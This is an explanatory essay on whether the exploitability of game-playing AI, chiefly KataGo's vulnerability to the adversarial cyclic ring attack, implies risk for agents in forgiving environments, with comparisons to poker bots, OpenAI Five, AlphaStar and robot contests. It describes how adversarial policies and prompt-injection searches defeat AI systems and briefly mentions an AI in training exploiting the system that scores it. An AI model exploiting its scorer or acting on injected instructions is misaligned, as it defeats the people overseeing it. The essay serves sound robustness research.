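# Whether exploitability in zero-sum games such as Go matters for agents in more forgiving environments

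## What exploitability is, and why Go may be a special case

In game theory, exploitability measures how much a player can lose to an opponent who has found the player's weaknesses. In a recent example from computer Go, the strongest programs play far better than any human but consistently misjudge certain kinds of position. An opponent trained to find those positions can win most of its games against them.

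One large mistake is often enough to lose a game of Go. AI agents are programs that carry out tasks with many steps, such as writing software or arranging travel, and much of their work today is more forgiving. An agent can keep a copy of the old file, stop to ask a question, or repair the damage later, and usually nobody is studying it for weak points. So it is unclear how much the Go results imply about such agents, and people draw opposite conclusions.

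### Exploitability in rock-paper-scissors

In a zero-sum game, whatever one player gains, the other loses. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a win can count as 1 point, a loss as −1 and a tie as 0. A best response is the strategy that does best against a particular fixed opponent. Against someone who always throws rock, the best response is to throw paper every time, which gains 1 point a round. If the opponent instead throws rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, paper is still the best response, but it wins only half the rounds and loses a quarter of them, for an average gain of 1/4 of a point. Against someone who picks all three with equal probability, no strategy gains anything on average. That even mix is perfect play in this game. The value of a game is the average result when both sides play perfectly, which here is 0.

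An agent's exploitability is how much more an opponent wins by playing a best response to it than the opponent could win against perfect play. For the three players above, it is 1, 1/4 and 0. *Anticipatory Fictitious Play* (2022) gives a formula for any game with a finite table of payoffs A. If a player chooses moves with probabilities x, the exploitability of x is v* − min(xᵀA), where v* is the value of the game and min(xᵀA) is the player's worst-case payoff.

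An adversarial policy is a strategy trained to beat one particular agent, and it may be weak against others. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, always throwing paper beats a player who always throws rock but loses to one who always throws scissors. The "victim" is the fixed agent that the adversarial policy is trained against.

Nobody can compute an exact best response in a large game such as Go, which has roughly 10¹⁷² possible positions (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023, *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*). But if the victim's strategy is fixed, the attacker can treat the victim as part of the environment, and finding an attack becomes an ordinary learning problem. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020, *Approximate Exploitability*) trained approximate best responses this way in several games. This method gives only a lower bound on exploitability, because training may miss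 a better attack.

Exploitability has two limits. First, it is coarse when a game counts only wins and losses. Timbers and colleagues compare a strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play with a program that always resigns. Both are maximally exploitable, though the strong program is the better player, so they suggest also looking at how much training an attacker needs to win.

The other limit is that exploitability measures distance from perfect play in zero-sum games, but in other games an agent may be exploitable because it behaves well. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) attacked simulated robots only in zero-sum contests, because even the optimal policy may be exploitable in a collaborative activity like driving. For example, any pedestrian can hold up a driver who brakes for people in the road, but braking is still the right thing to do.

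### The Go that the argument needs

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on the intersections of a 19 by 19 grid, and each tries to control more of the board than the other. The empty points next to a stone are its liberties. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group and share their liberties. When the opponent fills a group's last liberty, the opponent removes the whole group from the board. The points where it stood then become the opponent's territory, according to the British Go Association's *How to Play*.

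A capture therefore counts twice under the scoring that Go programs commonly use, which awards each player the points of the board they control. Losing a group of 40 stones takes 40 points from one player and gives 40 to the other, a swing of 80 on a board of 361 points, not counting the territory the group was protecting.

Even so, losing a group doesn't always mean losing the game. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) notes that players sometimes sacrifice a group to gain influence elsewhere. The paper also measures how strongly the groups on a board depend on each other. Players can treat each local fight separately when the dependence is weak, but one move can change the status of several groups when it is strong.

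The margin of victory in Go also doesn't matter, so the number of points a mistake gives up matters less than whether it changes who wins. A player who is 60 points ahead can give up 50 and still win, but one who is 10 points ahead and gives up 12 loses the game, just as they would after giving up 200.

Wang and colleagues trained adversarial policies against KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. The policies won most games by luring KataGo into building a large ring-shaped group that it wrongly evaluated as safe, then capturing the group. The same policies lose to human amateurs, but a human expert who studied their games learned to beat several top programs in the same way.

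### Two opposed inferences

On one view, the finding is mostly about Go. A blind spot is fatal there because the decisive move can't be taken back and the result depends on a single game against an opponent who profits from every mistake. Without those conditions, the same blind spot might only delay an agent by a few minutes. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023) also reports that the fatal positions seldom occur in games between humans, although an attacker can produce them reliably. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be "unusually vulnerable" and call for tests in other settings.

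The researchers who attacked KataGo mostly lean the other way. They regard Go as a favourable case for robustness, meaning good performance in the worst case, so that failure there is bad news for everything harder. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, give several reasons:

- Go programs are far above human level on average, so lack of skill cannot explain the failure.
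- The attack surface is narrow. An attacker can only make legal moves, whereas someone who wants to mislead a language model can write anything.
- Go is adversarial by nature, so a program that learns to resist attack is simply learning to play better. In some other fields, such as image recognition, resisting attack can come at the expense of accuracy on ordinary inputs.
- The designers of a defence had a clear target, because the ring attack is regular enough that a person can explain to a novice how to stop it.

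KataGo also trained by playing against itself, which should expose easy weaknesses, and it searches possible continuations before each move. Wang and colleagues chose to attack it because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. Tseng and colleagues tried three kinds of defence and found that newly trained attackers got past each of them. They concluded that robustness will probably be even harder to achieve in open-ended applications.

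Contrasting KataGo with language models was reasonable in 2023, when language models were still below human level at many tasks, but that contrast is much weaker now. The points about the attack surface and about training against an opponent hold up better. An agent that reads email and web pages receives a far wider range of inputs than a Go program does, and most of its training did not involve anyone trying to beat it.

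### The chance of an error and its cost

Shortly after the Go results appeared, a commenter in an online discussion called them impressive but unsurprising, since neural networks have no useful worst-case guarantees. The commenter thought a different question deserved more attention: "when do these failures actually matter?"

Let p be the chance that an agent makes a certain kind of error during a task, and c the loss that error causes. The agent's expected loss per task is the sum of p × c over all the kinds of error it can make. The argument that Go is a favourable case concerns p. It holds that if even KataGo is easy to lead into error, other agents will be too. The argument that Go is a special case concerns c. Both can be true, since an agent might be easier to fool than KataGo and still lose less as a result.

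An agent can err two thousand times as often as another and still lose slightly less time on average. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one agent errs in one task out of five and needs a minute to repair each error, while another errs in one task out of ten thousand but destroys a 40-hour week of work each time. The expected loss is 0.2 minutes per task for the first agent and 0.24 minutes for the second.

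If an opponent can trigger errors at will, the careless agent loses one minute per task even if it slips in every one. The careful agent loses 1,200 minutes per task on average if the opponent can trigger its one bad error in even half its tasks. An opponent can change p enormously, but c limits the damage.

In a game that counts only wins and losses, exploitability combines p and c into one number. The opponent chooses the situations, so p is as high as it can be, and c is always one whole game. This is why the chess program with a single flaw gets the same score as the program that always resigns. High exploitability in Go therefore doesn't by itself show how much harm the same flaw would do in another environment.

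The Go researchers do discuss the consequences of mistakes, but mostly through examples where they are serious. Wang and colleagues mention automated trading and autonomous vehicles, and Gleave and colleagues add critical infrastructure. These warnings are fair for those settings, but they leave open what happens in the large amount of ordinary work where a mistake does little harm.

### Five properties of a forgiving environment

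An environment is forgiving if a typical mistake does little harm, or if the agent can repair the mistake before it decides the outcome. That description covers at least five properties, and an environment can have some without the others.

**Reversibility.** A Go player may not move a stone once it is on the board, as the University of Bristol's *Basic rules* state, and most rule sets forbid any move that would recreate an earlier position. In practice, a mistake is reversible if the player can still reach a position as good as the one before it, which is often possible early in a game. When a huge ring of stones is captured late in the game, however, Wang and colleagues describe the score as shifting "decisively and unrecoverably". In software work, too, a programmer can restore an old version of a file in seconds but cannot take back a customer's private data once it has been sent.

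An environment or system has **redundancy** when something else takes over after one part fails. A Go player has some redundancy with several independent groups, but almost none if all their stones belong to one ring. Redundancy does not require reversibility. For example, a company that permanently loses a server may be barely affected if three others hold the same data.

An agent can repair a mistake only if it learns of it in time. KataGo typically rates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of a game it goes on to lose, and that estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture. A failed software test reveals a mistake in seconds, while an error in a tax return may come to light years later, when it can still be corrected but at far greater expense.

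The Go researchers had warned that an AI system in training may learn to exploit a second system that scores its work. In the same online discussion, one critic replied that people keep correcting the scoring system during training, so the weakness mainly means that more human feedback is needed. One of the researchers largely accepted this for tasks whose results a person can judge, but doubted it for tasks too complex for a person to judge.

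A Go program plays alone, while an agent at work can often ask a colleague or hand over the task. But an agent asks for help only when it has doubts, and one with KataGo's 99% confidence would have no reason to ask. Access to help therefore does little about errors caused by blind spots unless somebody else is checking.

KataGo's weaknesses did almost no harm until someone trained a program to look for them. Many enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since its release in 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weaknesses they later found.

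The earlier robot contests allow a more direct comparison, because Gleave and colleagues also tested their victims against opponents that moved at random or lay limp. In the sumo contests, and in a game where a runner has to get past a blocker, these opponents won less than 1% of the time. The trained adversary in the runner's game also never stood up, but it won 86% of the time. Defeating those victims therefore took a search for their weaknesses, not just unfamiliar behaviour. In a penalty shoot-out, however, random and limp opponents won 30% to 50% of the time, so some agents fail without anyone trying to make them fail.

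Optimizing opponents also exist outside games. *AutoDojo* (2026) is a benchmark for prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in text that a language-model agent will read. When a defender trains a detector on its attacks, AutoDojo searches again for wording that the new detector misses. The defences that held up best restrict which sources an agent may use for the details of an action, such as the address it sends a file to, and do not depend on recognizing malicious text. They reduce the harm from being fooled more than the chance of it. An agent exposed to such an attacker may still have backups, quick feedback and a helpful supervisor, which is a good reason to consider the five properties separately.

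### Why the question bears on consistent preferences

The same distinctions apply to the argument that advanced agents will come under pressure to have consistent preferences, because inconsistent ones leave them open to a money pump. A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that together are certain to leave it worse off. This is a claim about exploitability, where the inconsistency corresponds to the blind spot and the trader to the adversary. The strength of the pressure depends on how likely anyone is to offer such a series of trades, and on how much the agent loses before it notices and stops. An agent that seldom meets such trades, or that can cancel a bad trade the next day, could keep its inconsistent preferences for a long time and lose very little.

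## Experiments in Go: how one misjudged group loses the game

The main evidence that a far superhuman agent can lose to a weak opponent comes from games in which Wang and colleagues used the ring attack against KataGo. KataGo had many chances to save its stones and did not take them, which matters for whether the result carries over to other settings.

### Training the attacker

KataGo combines a neural network with search. For any position, the network outputs a probability for each next move and an estimate of the chance of winning. The search looks ahead through possible continuations and uses the network to evaluate them. The number of visits is the number of positions the search examines before each move. Wang and colleagues estimate that, without search, the version they attacked plays like a weak professional. They estimate that it surpasses the best humans at around 128 visits and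 is far stronger than any human at 4,096.

KataGo had trained against itself, but the attacker trained against a frozen copy of KataGo, which could not adapt to its losses. The attacker could also query KataGo's network about any position, and it used the outputs to predict KataGo's replies when it looked ahead. During a game it could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

The attacker started from a random network, and a player that loses every game learns slowly. The researchers therefore first matched it with early, weak versions of KataGo and switched to a stronger version whenever it won often enough. Towards the end they raised KataGo's search in steps to 131,072 visits.

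An early attacker could beat KataGo when KataGo played without search. It provoked KataGo into passing when ending the game meant losing it. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing early, and this attacker lost all 1,000 test games. Another attacker learned to exploit the new rule by setting up positions where passing is right and every other move loses stones.

When the researchers repeated the training against the repaired program, the attacker learned to use the ring, a strategy they call the cyclic attack. Training this attacker took about 14% of the computing power that went into KataGo. Using only 600 visits per move, it won 97% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, and the passing rule made little difference. When KataGo used ten million visits, which take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games. With so few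 games, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 84%.

### One game from setup to capture

Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, analysed the attacker's play. In a typical game that Wang and colleagues describe, the attacker played White and KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits.

The attacker, playing White, opened badly, and before move 10 KataGo estimated its own chance of winning at above 90%. At move 20 the attacker began a small square group in one quarter of the board. By ordinary standards this group was dead, meaning that White could not save it from capture. Elsewhere the attacker stayed near the edges and left the centre to KataGo. The analysis suggests that this made KataGo more likely to ignore later moves in the centre, because it was already strong there.

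At move 74 the attacker, playing White, began to use its small group of "dead" stones. Over the next hundred or so moves, it led KataGo to surround them with a group that formed a closed loop. Meanwhile, the attacker surrounded the loop from outside.

Until move 189, KataGo, playing Black, could still have saved the ring and won by a huge margin. The saving moves were simple, and even someone who had played for only a few months might have found one. After move 189, KataGo could no longer win, though the game went on for another 109 moves.

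This game was quite forgiving for a long time. KataGo could have saved the ring on any of its more than 50 turns between moves 74 and 189, but it never did because it evaluated the ring as safe.

### KataGo's estimate falls too late

Wang and colleagues also measured how many moves before the capture KataGo had its last chance to win. The average was 6.4 moves in a sample of games where KataGo used little search, and 8.4 in a sample where it used ten million visits. KataGo's estimate of its winning chances often collapses only one move before the capture, which is usually several moves too late to save the game.

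The gap can be much longer. In one of Pelrine's own games against a KataGo program on a public server, the ring could no longer be saved at move 189, but the program did not resign until move 237. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's summary page, describes the victim as confident of victory "even many moves after it has irreversibly lost". In some other games, the estimate swings wildly before it settles on a loss, which gives an earlier warning.

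KataGo can partly check its evaluation of a position by searching more. To test how much this helps, the team took ten positions that KataGo could still have won but where it had played a losing move at 1,600 visits. With 500,000 visits, it chose a winning move in eight of them. But an attacker trained against deeper search sets longer traps. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost at a million visits, it still chose a losing move after a billion. The extra search relies on the same faulty evaluation, which limits how much it can correct.

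### Why the network misjudges rings

David Wu, who created KataGo, has suggested an explanation. Each layer of KataGo's network passes information only between neighbouring points, so information crosses the board in small steps. Such a network could naturally count a group's liberties by having each stone pass on a running total. A stone that receives a count of 3 from its eastern neighbour, and has one free point to its north, would pass 4 to its western neighbour.

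This works if the group branches like a tree. But in a ring, the total can travel round and count the same liberties two or three times. A group that is close to capture then looks very safe. Wu was more than 70% confident that this account is broadly right. It fits the fact that the misjudgement disappears when someone edits the position to break the ring, even if the group inside stays surrounded. The misjudgement also disappeared when Wang and colleagues changed the colour of a single stone, which barely affected the score or the best moves.

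A correct method would have to track which stones it had already counted, which is harder to learn. Wu estimates that large, vulnerable rings occur naturally in fewer than 0.1% of games, so KataGo had little to gain from learning such a method. KataGo's training environment was forgiving in the sense that its usual opponent, a copy of itself, hardly ever triggered the flaw. The flaw therefore persisted, even though it could lose a whole game.

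### The attacker's mistakes go unpunished

The attacker is a poor Go player. A novice from the team beat it by 36.5 and 65.5 points, according to *Human games*, a page of records on the project's website. The attacker also played more than 2,300 games on a public server, where it ranked at about 17 kyu, a novice's level.

The attacker sometimes mishandles even the ring. Wang and colleagues examined ten games that the attacker lost to KataGo, and in all ten it had set up a ring or something very close to one. In four, the attacker could have captured the ring immediately or on its next turn, but let KataGo save it. In the other six, KataGo broke out, usually with moves that also made sense as a way for a player who is far ahead to tidy up. In a separate set of 50 games against KataGo at a million visits, the attacker lost nine, after reaching a winning position in five of them.

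In an online discussion, an experienced Go player who watched the games reported that the attacker blunders even in games it wins. It often reaches a winning position, loses it several times, and still wins. KataGo misses these chances because its evaluation never shows that the ring is in danger.

A mistake in Go therefore hurts a player only when the opponent can take advantage of it. The attacker makes far more mistakes than KataGo does, but it has learned to exploit KataGo's one serious error, while KataGo does not recognize the attacker's errors around the ring. How forgiving a game is for a player depends partly on the opponent, even when the players follow the same rules.

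A much weaker, early version of KataGo resisted one attack better than later versions did. Partway through training, the attacker used a forerunner of the cyclic attack, aimed at large groups that were short of liberties. Its win rate rose against later versions of KataGo but fell against the early one. Wang and colleagues think the early version survived because it played many defensive moves when it was far ahead, and some of them happened to save the group. Human beginners also do this, since they can't tell when a defence is necessary. The explanation is based on a reading of sample games, and nobody has tested it directly. If it is right, an agent with a comfortable lead can protect itself against unknown blind spots by giving up some of that lead for precautions that look unnecessary.

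### Other Go programs have the same flaw

Wang and colleagues tried the attacker, without further training, on two other superhuman programs. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo. Those rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat these programs.

The low rates are probably due more to the attacker than to the programs. The attacker predicted its opponents' replies as if they were KataGo, so it often got their moves wrong. Wu checked test positions by hand in Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, and found that all three badly misjudge rings. If one program is used to check another with the same flaw, it would approve the same losing moves.

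People transfer the attack to other programs much better. Pelrine, the expert who learned it from the attacker's games, beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits without a computer's help. According to *Human games*, Pelrine also won 6 of 9 games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits, and 14 of 15 against the strongest program then available on the public server. Other players have since used the attack on several more programs.

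Pelrine then gave that last program a handicap of extra stones at the start of the game, and still won when it had three, five and nine. Even nine stones did not make up for the program's vulnerability to the cyclic attack, though a human professional who received that many would win virtually every game against anyone. For comparison, participants in an online discussion in 2026 reported that Shin Jin-seo, a top professional, had won two of three games against KataGo after receiving a two-stone handicap, apparently without using the cyclic attack.

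### Three attempts at a defence

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games from positions with rings, at first 0.08% and later a few tenths of a percent. Within months, the original attacker won none of 50 games against a new network using only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the new network, and the attacker's win rate recovered to 47% with the network using 4,096 visits.

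Tseng and colleagues tested this defence in later versions of KataGo, along with two defences of their own. The first was nine rounds of training. In each round, KataGo trained partly against the latest attacker, and the attacker then trained against the improved KataGo. The second replaced KataGo's network with a vision transformer, which can directly combine information from distant parts of the board. The table shows how new attackers performed against each defence.

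| Defended program | New attack | Program's visits | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Cyclic, from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Cyclic, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds | Cyclic, trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
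| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences helped. *Beyond the Board*, the team's summary of this work, reports that the attacker with a 65% win rate against the December 2023 network won 27% of games when KataGo used 65,536 visits. After the nine rounds, KataGo also beat all the earlier attackers reliably with moderate search. But the separately trained attacker needed less than 5% of the computing power used for the defended program, and it had never trained against the intermediate versions.

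A KataGo developer commented on *Beyond the Board* that there are too many kinds of ring for KataGo to learn them one by one. Rings differ in size, in how many liberties each group has, and in whether the group inside can survive, among other things. KataGo's knowledge of ordinary fights doesn't carry over well to rings, and its training games contain too few rings to make up for this. Each new attacker ends up exploiting one or two of the remaining weaknesses.

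The "gift" attack exploits a different blind spot. KataGo lets the attacker capture two stones in a position where KataGo needs to capture one back, but a rule against repeating earlier positions forbids the recapture. The rule almost never matters in normal play, and KataGo's developer found that the network's output in these positions was the same whichever version of the rule applied. The trap is only two or three moves deep, so more search fixes it more easily than the cyclic attack.

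The vision transformer's losses count against part of Wu's explanation, because that network does not have to pass information from neighbour to neighbour. The rarity of rings in self-play remains a likely cause. In 2026 KataGo itself moved to a transformer-based design. *Transformers are here*, an announcement from AI Sensei, which sells Go analysis, reports "fewer misreads in complicated fights". That is an improvement in ordinary analysis, and an attacker trained against the new network would be a much harder test. The earlier transformer failed a test of that kind.

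The most encouraging result for agents outside Go may be that Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little computing power. In the nine-round arms race, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing power as defending against them. An agent whose operators can update it after a loss is therefore in a better position than the frozen KataGo, at least until someone finds a new attack.

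### Play without an optimizing opponent

KataGo was in public use for years without a known exploit, and Wang and colleagues also tested it directly against weaker opposition. They used simple strategies that nobody had optimized against KataGo, such as playing random moves, playing along the edge, and mirroring its moves. Playing along the edge won 45% of games when KataGo played Black without search and without the passing rule. None of the strategies worked well once KataGo used at least four visits. So odd play alone exposed some weaknesses, but only in a version of KataGo that hardly anyone would use for serious play.

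Suppose a vulnerable ring appears in one ordinary game out of a thousand, the upper end of Wu's estimate, and that KataGo loses every such game. The flaw then lowers KataGo's win rate by 0.1 percentage points. Against the trained attacker at 4,096 visits, it lowers the win rate by about 97 points. Each failure loses one game in both cases, so the thousandfold difference comes entirely from how often the flaw decides a game.

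The low rate in ordinary play was not permanent. Finding the attack took a lot of computing power, but once the games were public, other people could learn it and win without a computer's help. An agent that has gone years without meeting an attacker may therefore become much easier to exploit within weeks, even if the agent doesn't change.

### No experiment made the game more forgiving

The researchers varied KataGo's search, network and training, and the size of the board, but not the consequences of a mistake or whether KataGo could undo it. In every experiment, a game counted only as a win or a loss, and KataGo could not get outside help.

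Pelrine's handicap games come closest to a forgiving environment, since the extra stones gave the program more room for error, but it still lost. *Human games* notes, however, that in Pelrine's one loss in the 15-game series, the capture succeeded and the program still had enough points to win. So a program with a big enough lead can lose a ring of stones and still win, though a single game can't show how often this happens.

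A rule that let KataGo take back its last move whenever its estimate collapsed would rarely save the game, because its last chance to do so is typically six to eight moves before the capture. It would have to go back further and remember what went wrong, or it might well play into the same trap again.

Scoring by points could make a larger difference. Wang and colleagues note that the attacker either captures a large group or loses almost the whole board trying. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it gains 100 points when the attack works and loses 200 when it fails. It would then have to win more than two thirds of its games to gain points on average. The original attacker would still do so at 4,096 visits, but one that wins 42% of its games would lose an average of 74 points per game.

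## Experiments in other games: when exploitable agents still win

Nobody has tested KataGo in a version of Go where each point counts toward the reward, but poker works roughly that way, because players win or lose chips on each hand. Video games, simulated robots and simulated driving differ from Go in other ways, such as who the opponents are and whether they gain from the agent's mistakes. Most of these experiments date from 2016 to 2021, before language-model agents were in wide use.

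### Poker programs with large weaknesses and narrow margins

In heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, two players play a long series of short games called hands. Each player gets two private cards per hand, and up to five shared cards appear over four rounds of betting. A player can bet any number of their chips, or fold, which gives up the hand and whatever they have already bet. Every hand starts with two forced bets, the larger called the big blind.

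Poker players often measure results in big blinds per hand. Someone who folds every hand loses 0.75 on average, and professionals consider a win rate of 0.05 sizable.

The full game of no-limit poker has more than 10¹⁶⁰ decision points, so developers of poker programs in the mid-2010s solved a smaller version that treated similar cards as identical and allowed only a few bet sizes. Lisý and Bowling built a simple attacker to find out how exploitable these programs were in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (2016).

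The attacker can't see the program's cards, but it can look up how likely the program is to take each action with any pair. It starts by treating every pair as equally likely. Each time the program acts, the attacker multiplies each pair's probability by the chance that the program would take that action with that pair, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. For example, if the program always bets with strong pairs but only a tenth of the time with weak ones, a bet makes each weak pair ten times less likely relative to each strong one. The attacker then chooses the action that would earn the most if nobody bet again. That assumption is crude, but the attacker plays by the normal rules, so its average winnings are a lower bound on the program's exploitability.

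All four competition programs lost more than 3 big blinds per hand to this attacker, over four times what they would have lost by folding every hand. Slumbot and Act1, which had come second and third in the 2016 computer poker championship, lost 4.02 and 3.30. Yet matches between the championship's top three were all decided by less than 0.024 big blinds per hand. Slumbot had also beaten Act1, although Slumbot was the more exploitable of the two.

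The attacker won 3.76 big blinds per hand from Slumbot when it waited until the third round to bet, but only 0.76 when it could bet from the first round with the same choice of bets. Early bets often made Slumbot fold while the pot was still small. How much a player loses from a mistake in poker therefore depends on the size of the pot, and a patient opponent can let the pot grow before exploiting the mistake.

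Human professionals won far less from Claudico, a program that also relied on a simplified game. In 2015, a team of them beat it by 0.091 big blinds per hand, which is a large margin by poker standards but only about 3% of what the attacker won from similar programs. The comparison is rough because nobody ran the attacker against Claudico. Unlike the attacker, the professionals couldn't look up the program's probabilities, which probably explains much of the gap.

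A later program, DeepStack (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017), was stronger and harder to exploit. It works out its strategy afresh at each decision, using the actual cards. It beat 33 professionals by an average of 0.49 big blinds per hand over 44,852 hands. Lisý and Bowling's attacker lost at least 0.35 big blinds per hand to it in every configuration the team tried, though a more sophisticated attacker might still find a weakness.

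### Many small hands spread a loss and also add it up

In the championship's format, both players start every hand with 200 big blinds, regardless of earlier results. Slumbot's loss of 4 big blinds per hand is therefore 2% of its starting stack, and even losing the whole stack doesn't affect the next hand, whereas KataGo loses the whole game when it misjudges a ring of stones.

The losses still add up if nobody stops the program. Moravčík and colleagues asked each professional to play 3,000 hands. Over that many hands, Slumbot would lose about 12,000 big blinds to the attacker, or 60 full stacks. Luck mostly evens out over a match that long, so if only winning or losing the match counted, Slumbot would lose almost every time. Playing more hands makes an occasional error matter less, but it also lets an opponent keep profiting from a consistent one.

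How much a weakness costs therefore depends on how soon someone notices it. A rough rule is that a loss of L big blinds per hand stands out from luck after (2σ/L)² hands, where σ is the standard deviation of the result of one hand. The program has by then lost a total of 4σ²/L, which is larger when L is smaller. The DeepStack matches imply a σ of about 24 big blinds. On that figure:

- A loss of 4 big blinds per hand shows up after about 140 hands, at a total cost of roughly 570 big blinds.
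- A loss of 0.091 per hand, like Claudico's, takes almost 280,000 hands to show up and costs about 25,000 big blinds.

The smaller weakness does over 40 times as much damage before anyone can be confident that it exists. The DeepStack team used a statistical method that removes much of the luck from the results and cuts the standard deviation by 85%, which would reduce the number of hands needed to detect a weakness by a factor of about 44.

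### OpenAI Five wins 99.4% of its public games

Dota 2 is a video game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. A typical game lasts about 45 minutes, and a team that falls behind can often avoid fights and gather resources until it catches up.

OpenAI first built a program for a one-on-one version of Dota 2. It beat several top professionals, one of whom called it "unbeatable". At a public event, however, players tried to beat it by any means they could think of, and in over 1,000 games they found three kinds of successful exploit, according to OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017). In one, the player repeatedly lured the computer-controlled soldiers on the program's side into a chase around the map until the program's undefended tower fell.

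OpenAI Five played the full team game of Dota 2, with a restricted choice of characters, and beat the world champions 2–0 in April 2019. OpenAI then opened it to the public for four days, partly to learn whether it was exploitable too. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that it won 99.4% of 7,257 games against 3,193 teams. The human team abandoned the game in 3,140 of those wins, but the win rate is still 99.0% without them.

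OpenAI Five's 42 losses came against 29 teams. One team won ten games, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019), and three others won three in a row. These counts can't all be right, since they leave 23 wins for the other 25 teams. ONE Esports reports that the team with ten wins consistently used split-pushing, attacking in several places at once to avoid a single large fight. OpenAI Five relied heavily on large group fights, so split-pushing may have exploited a real weakness.

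Most teams had little time to study the program in four days, and the average team played only two or three games. An overall win rate also doesn't distinguish teams that lose to the program from the few that learn to beat it. The successful strategy had little time to spread the way the ring attack did in Go.

Berner and colleagues also trained a second agent from scratch, using the final version of their methods. It won over 98% of its games against OpenAI Five. In an evenly balanced game, a perfect player would hold any opponent to about a 50% win rate, so OpenAI Five was close to maximally exploitable even though it beat almost everyone who played it. The second agent was a better player with no special training against OpenAI Five, so high exploitability does not have to come from a strange blind spot like KataGo's.

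### AlphaStar trains against opponents that look for its flaws

AlphaStar, a DeepMind program for the strategy game StarCraft II, trained in a league of agents. Its developers had found that an agent in ordinary self-play can keep learning to beat its latest opponent while forgetting how to beat earlier ones. So they added "exploiters", agents meant to find weaknesses rather than to play well in general (DeepMind, *AlphaStar*, 2019).

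Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues describe two kinds of exploiter agent in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*. Main exploiters trained against the main agents, which were meant for actual play. League exploiters looked for strategies that no agent in the league could beat. The researchers saved copies of the exploiters as opponents for the main agents, and periodically reset many exploiters to an earlier state so that they would look for new strategies.

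The main agents played many of their games against opponents chosen with probability proportional to (1 − w)ᵖ, where w is the main agent's win rate against that opponent and p is positive. With p = 1, an opponent that the agent beats half the time appears five times as often as one it beats 90% of the time. This keeps a rare but damaging strategy in the training games. KataGo's self-play had no such mechanism, and its games rarely contained the rings it misjudged.

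In smaller test runs, the researchers compared leagues with and without exploiters. Adding main exploiters raised the main agents' Elo rating, a standard measure of playing strength, from 1540 to 1693. Adding league exploiters as well raised it to 1824. The league's score on a measure of resistance to exploitation rose from 6% to 35% and then to 62%. Playing strength and robustness therefore improved together, though the runs used one map and one pairing of the game's three factions.

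The full version of AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of human players on StarCraft II's public server. It played anonymously, so opponents could not study it over many games, and Vinyals and colleagues note that the trial did not directly measure exploitation under repeated play. One professional said he could still spot weaknesses. A later paper, *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, reports exploiters much better at finding flaws than AlphaStar's, which suggests that AlphaStar's missed some.

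### A robot that does better when it can't see its opponent

Gleave and colleagues trained an adversary to block a robot runner. It won 86% of the time, compared with 47% for a normal blocker. The adversary trained for less than 3% as many time steps as the runner.

The researchers then hid the blocker's position from the runner by always showing it the same typical starting position for the blocker. The blinded runner beat the adversary 99% of the time. But it won only 22% of its games against the normal blocker, compared with 53% when it could see the blocker.

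Blinding the runner is worthwhile only if it meets the adversary often enough. If a fraction q of its opponents are adversaries and the rest are normal, the sighted runner wins 0.53(1 − q) + 0.14q of its games and the blinded one wins 0.22(1 − q) + 0.99q. The sighted runner, though exploitable, therefore wins more often when q is below about 0.27. This calculation favours the blinded runner because the adversary had trained against the sighted one. An adversary trained against the blinded runner might find another way to win.

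Retraining had a similar drawback. After training against the adversary alone, the runner lost to it only about 10% of the time, but it also lost its skill against the normal blocker. Training against both preserved more of that skill, though the normal blocker still won 57% of games. New adversaries then beat both retrained runners, this time by tripping them, at least as often as the original adversary had beaten the original runner.

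### When the other side doesn't gain from the agent's loss

All of these contests are zero-sum. *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (Czempin and Gleave, 2022) argues that agents trained in positive-sum games, where both sides can gain, should be easier to exploit because they may have learned to cooperate in ways that others can abuse. This is plausible, but the paper offers it as background and does not test it. Its experiments used two zero-sum games.

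One of those experiments is still relevant to agents that exchange messages. In a simple pursuit game, the researchers found a successful adversary only after they let the two players send each other symbols. The symbols had no direct effect on the game, but they gave the adversary another way to influence the victim.

Even if cooperative agents are easier to exploit, they won't necessarily lose more. In a zero-sum game, the opponent's best strategy is also the most harmful one, because whatever the opponent gains, the agent loses. In other games, the two strategies can be very different. A driver in a hurry might save ten seconds by cutting in front of a cautious car, delaying it by two seconds. A driver who wants to cause a crash can do much more harm, but usually has to be in the crash too. An agent that faces mostly self-interested people may therefore lose much less than it would in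 the worst case.

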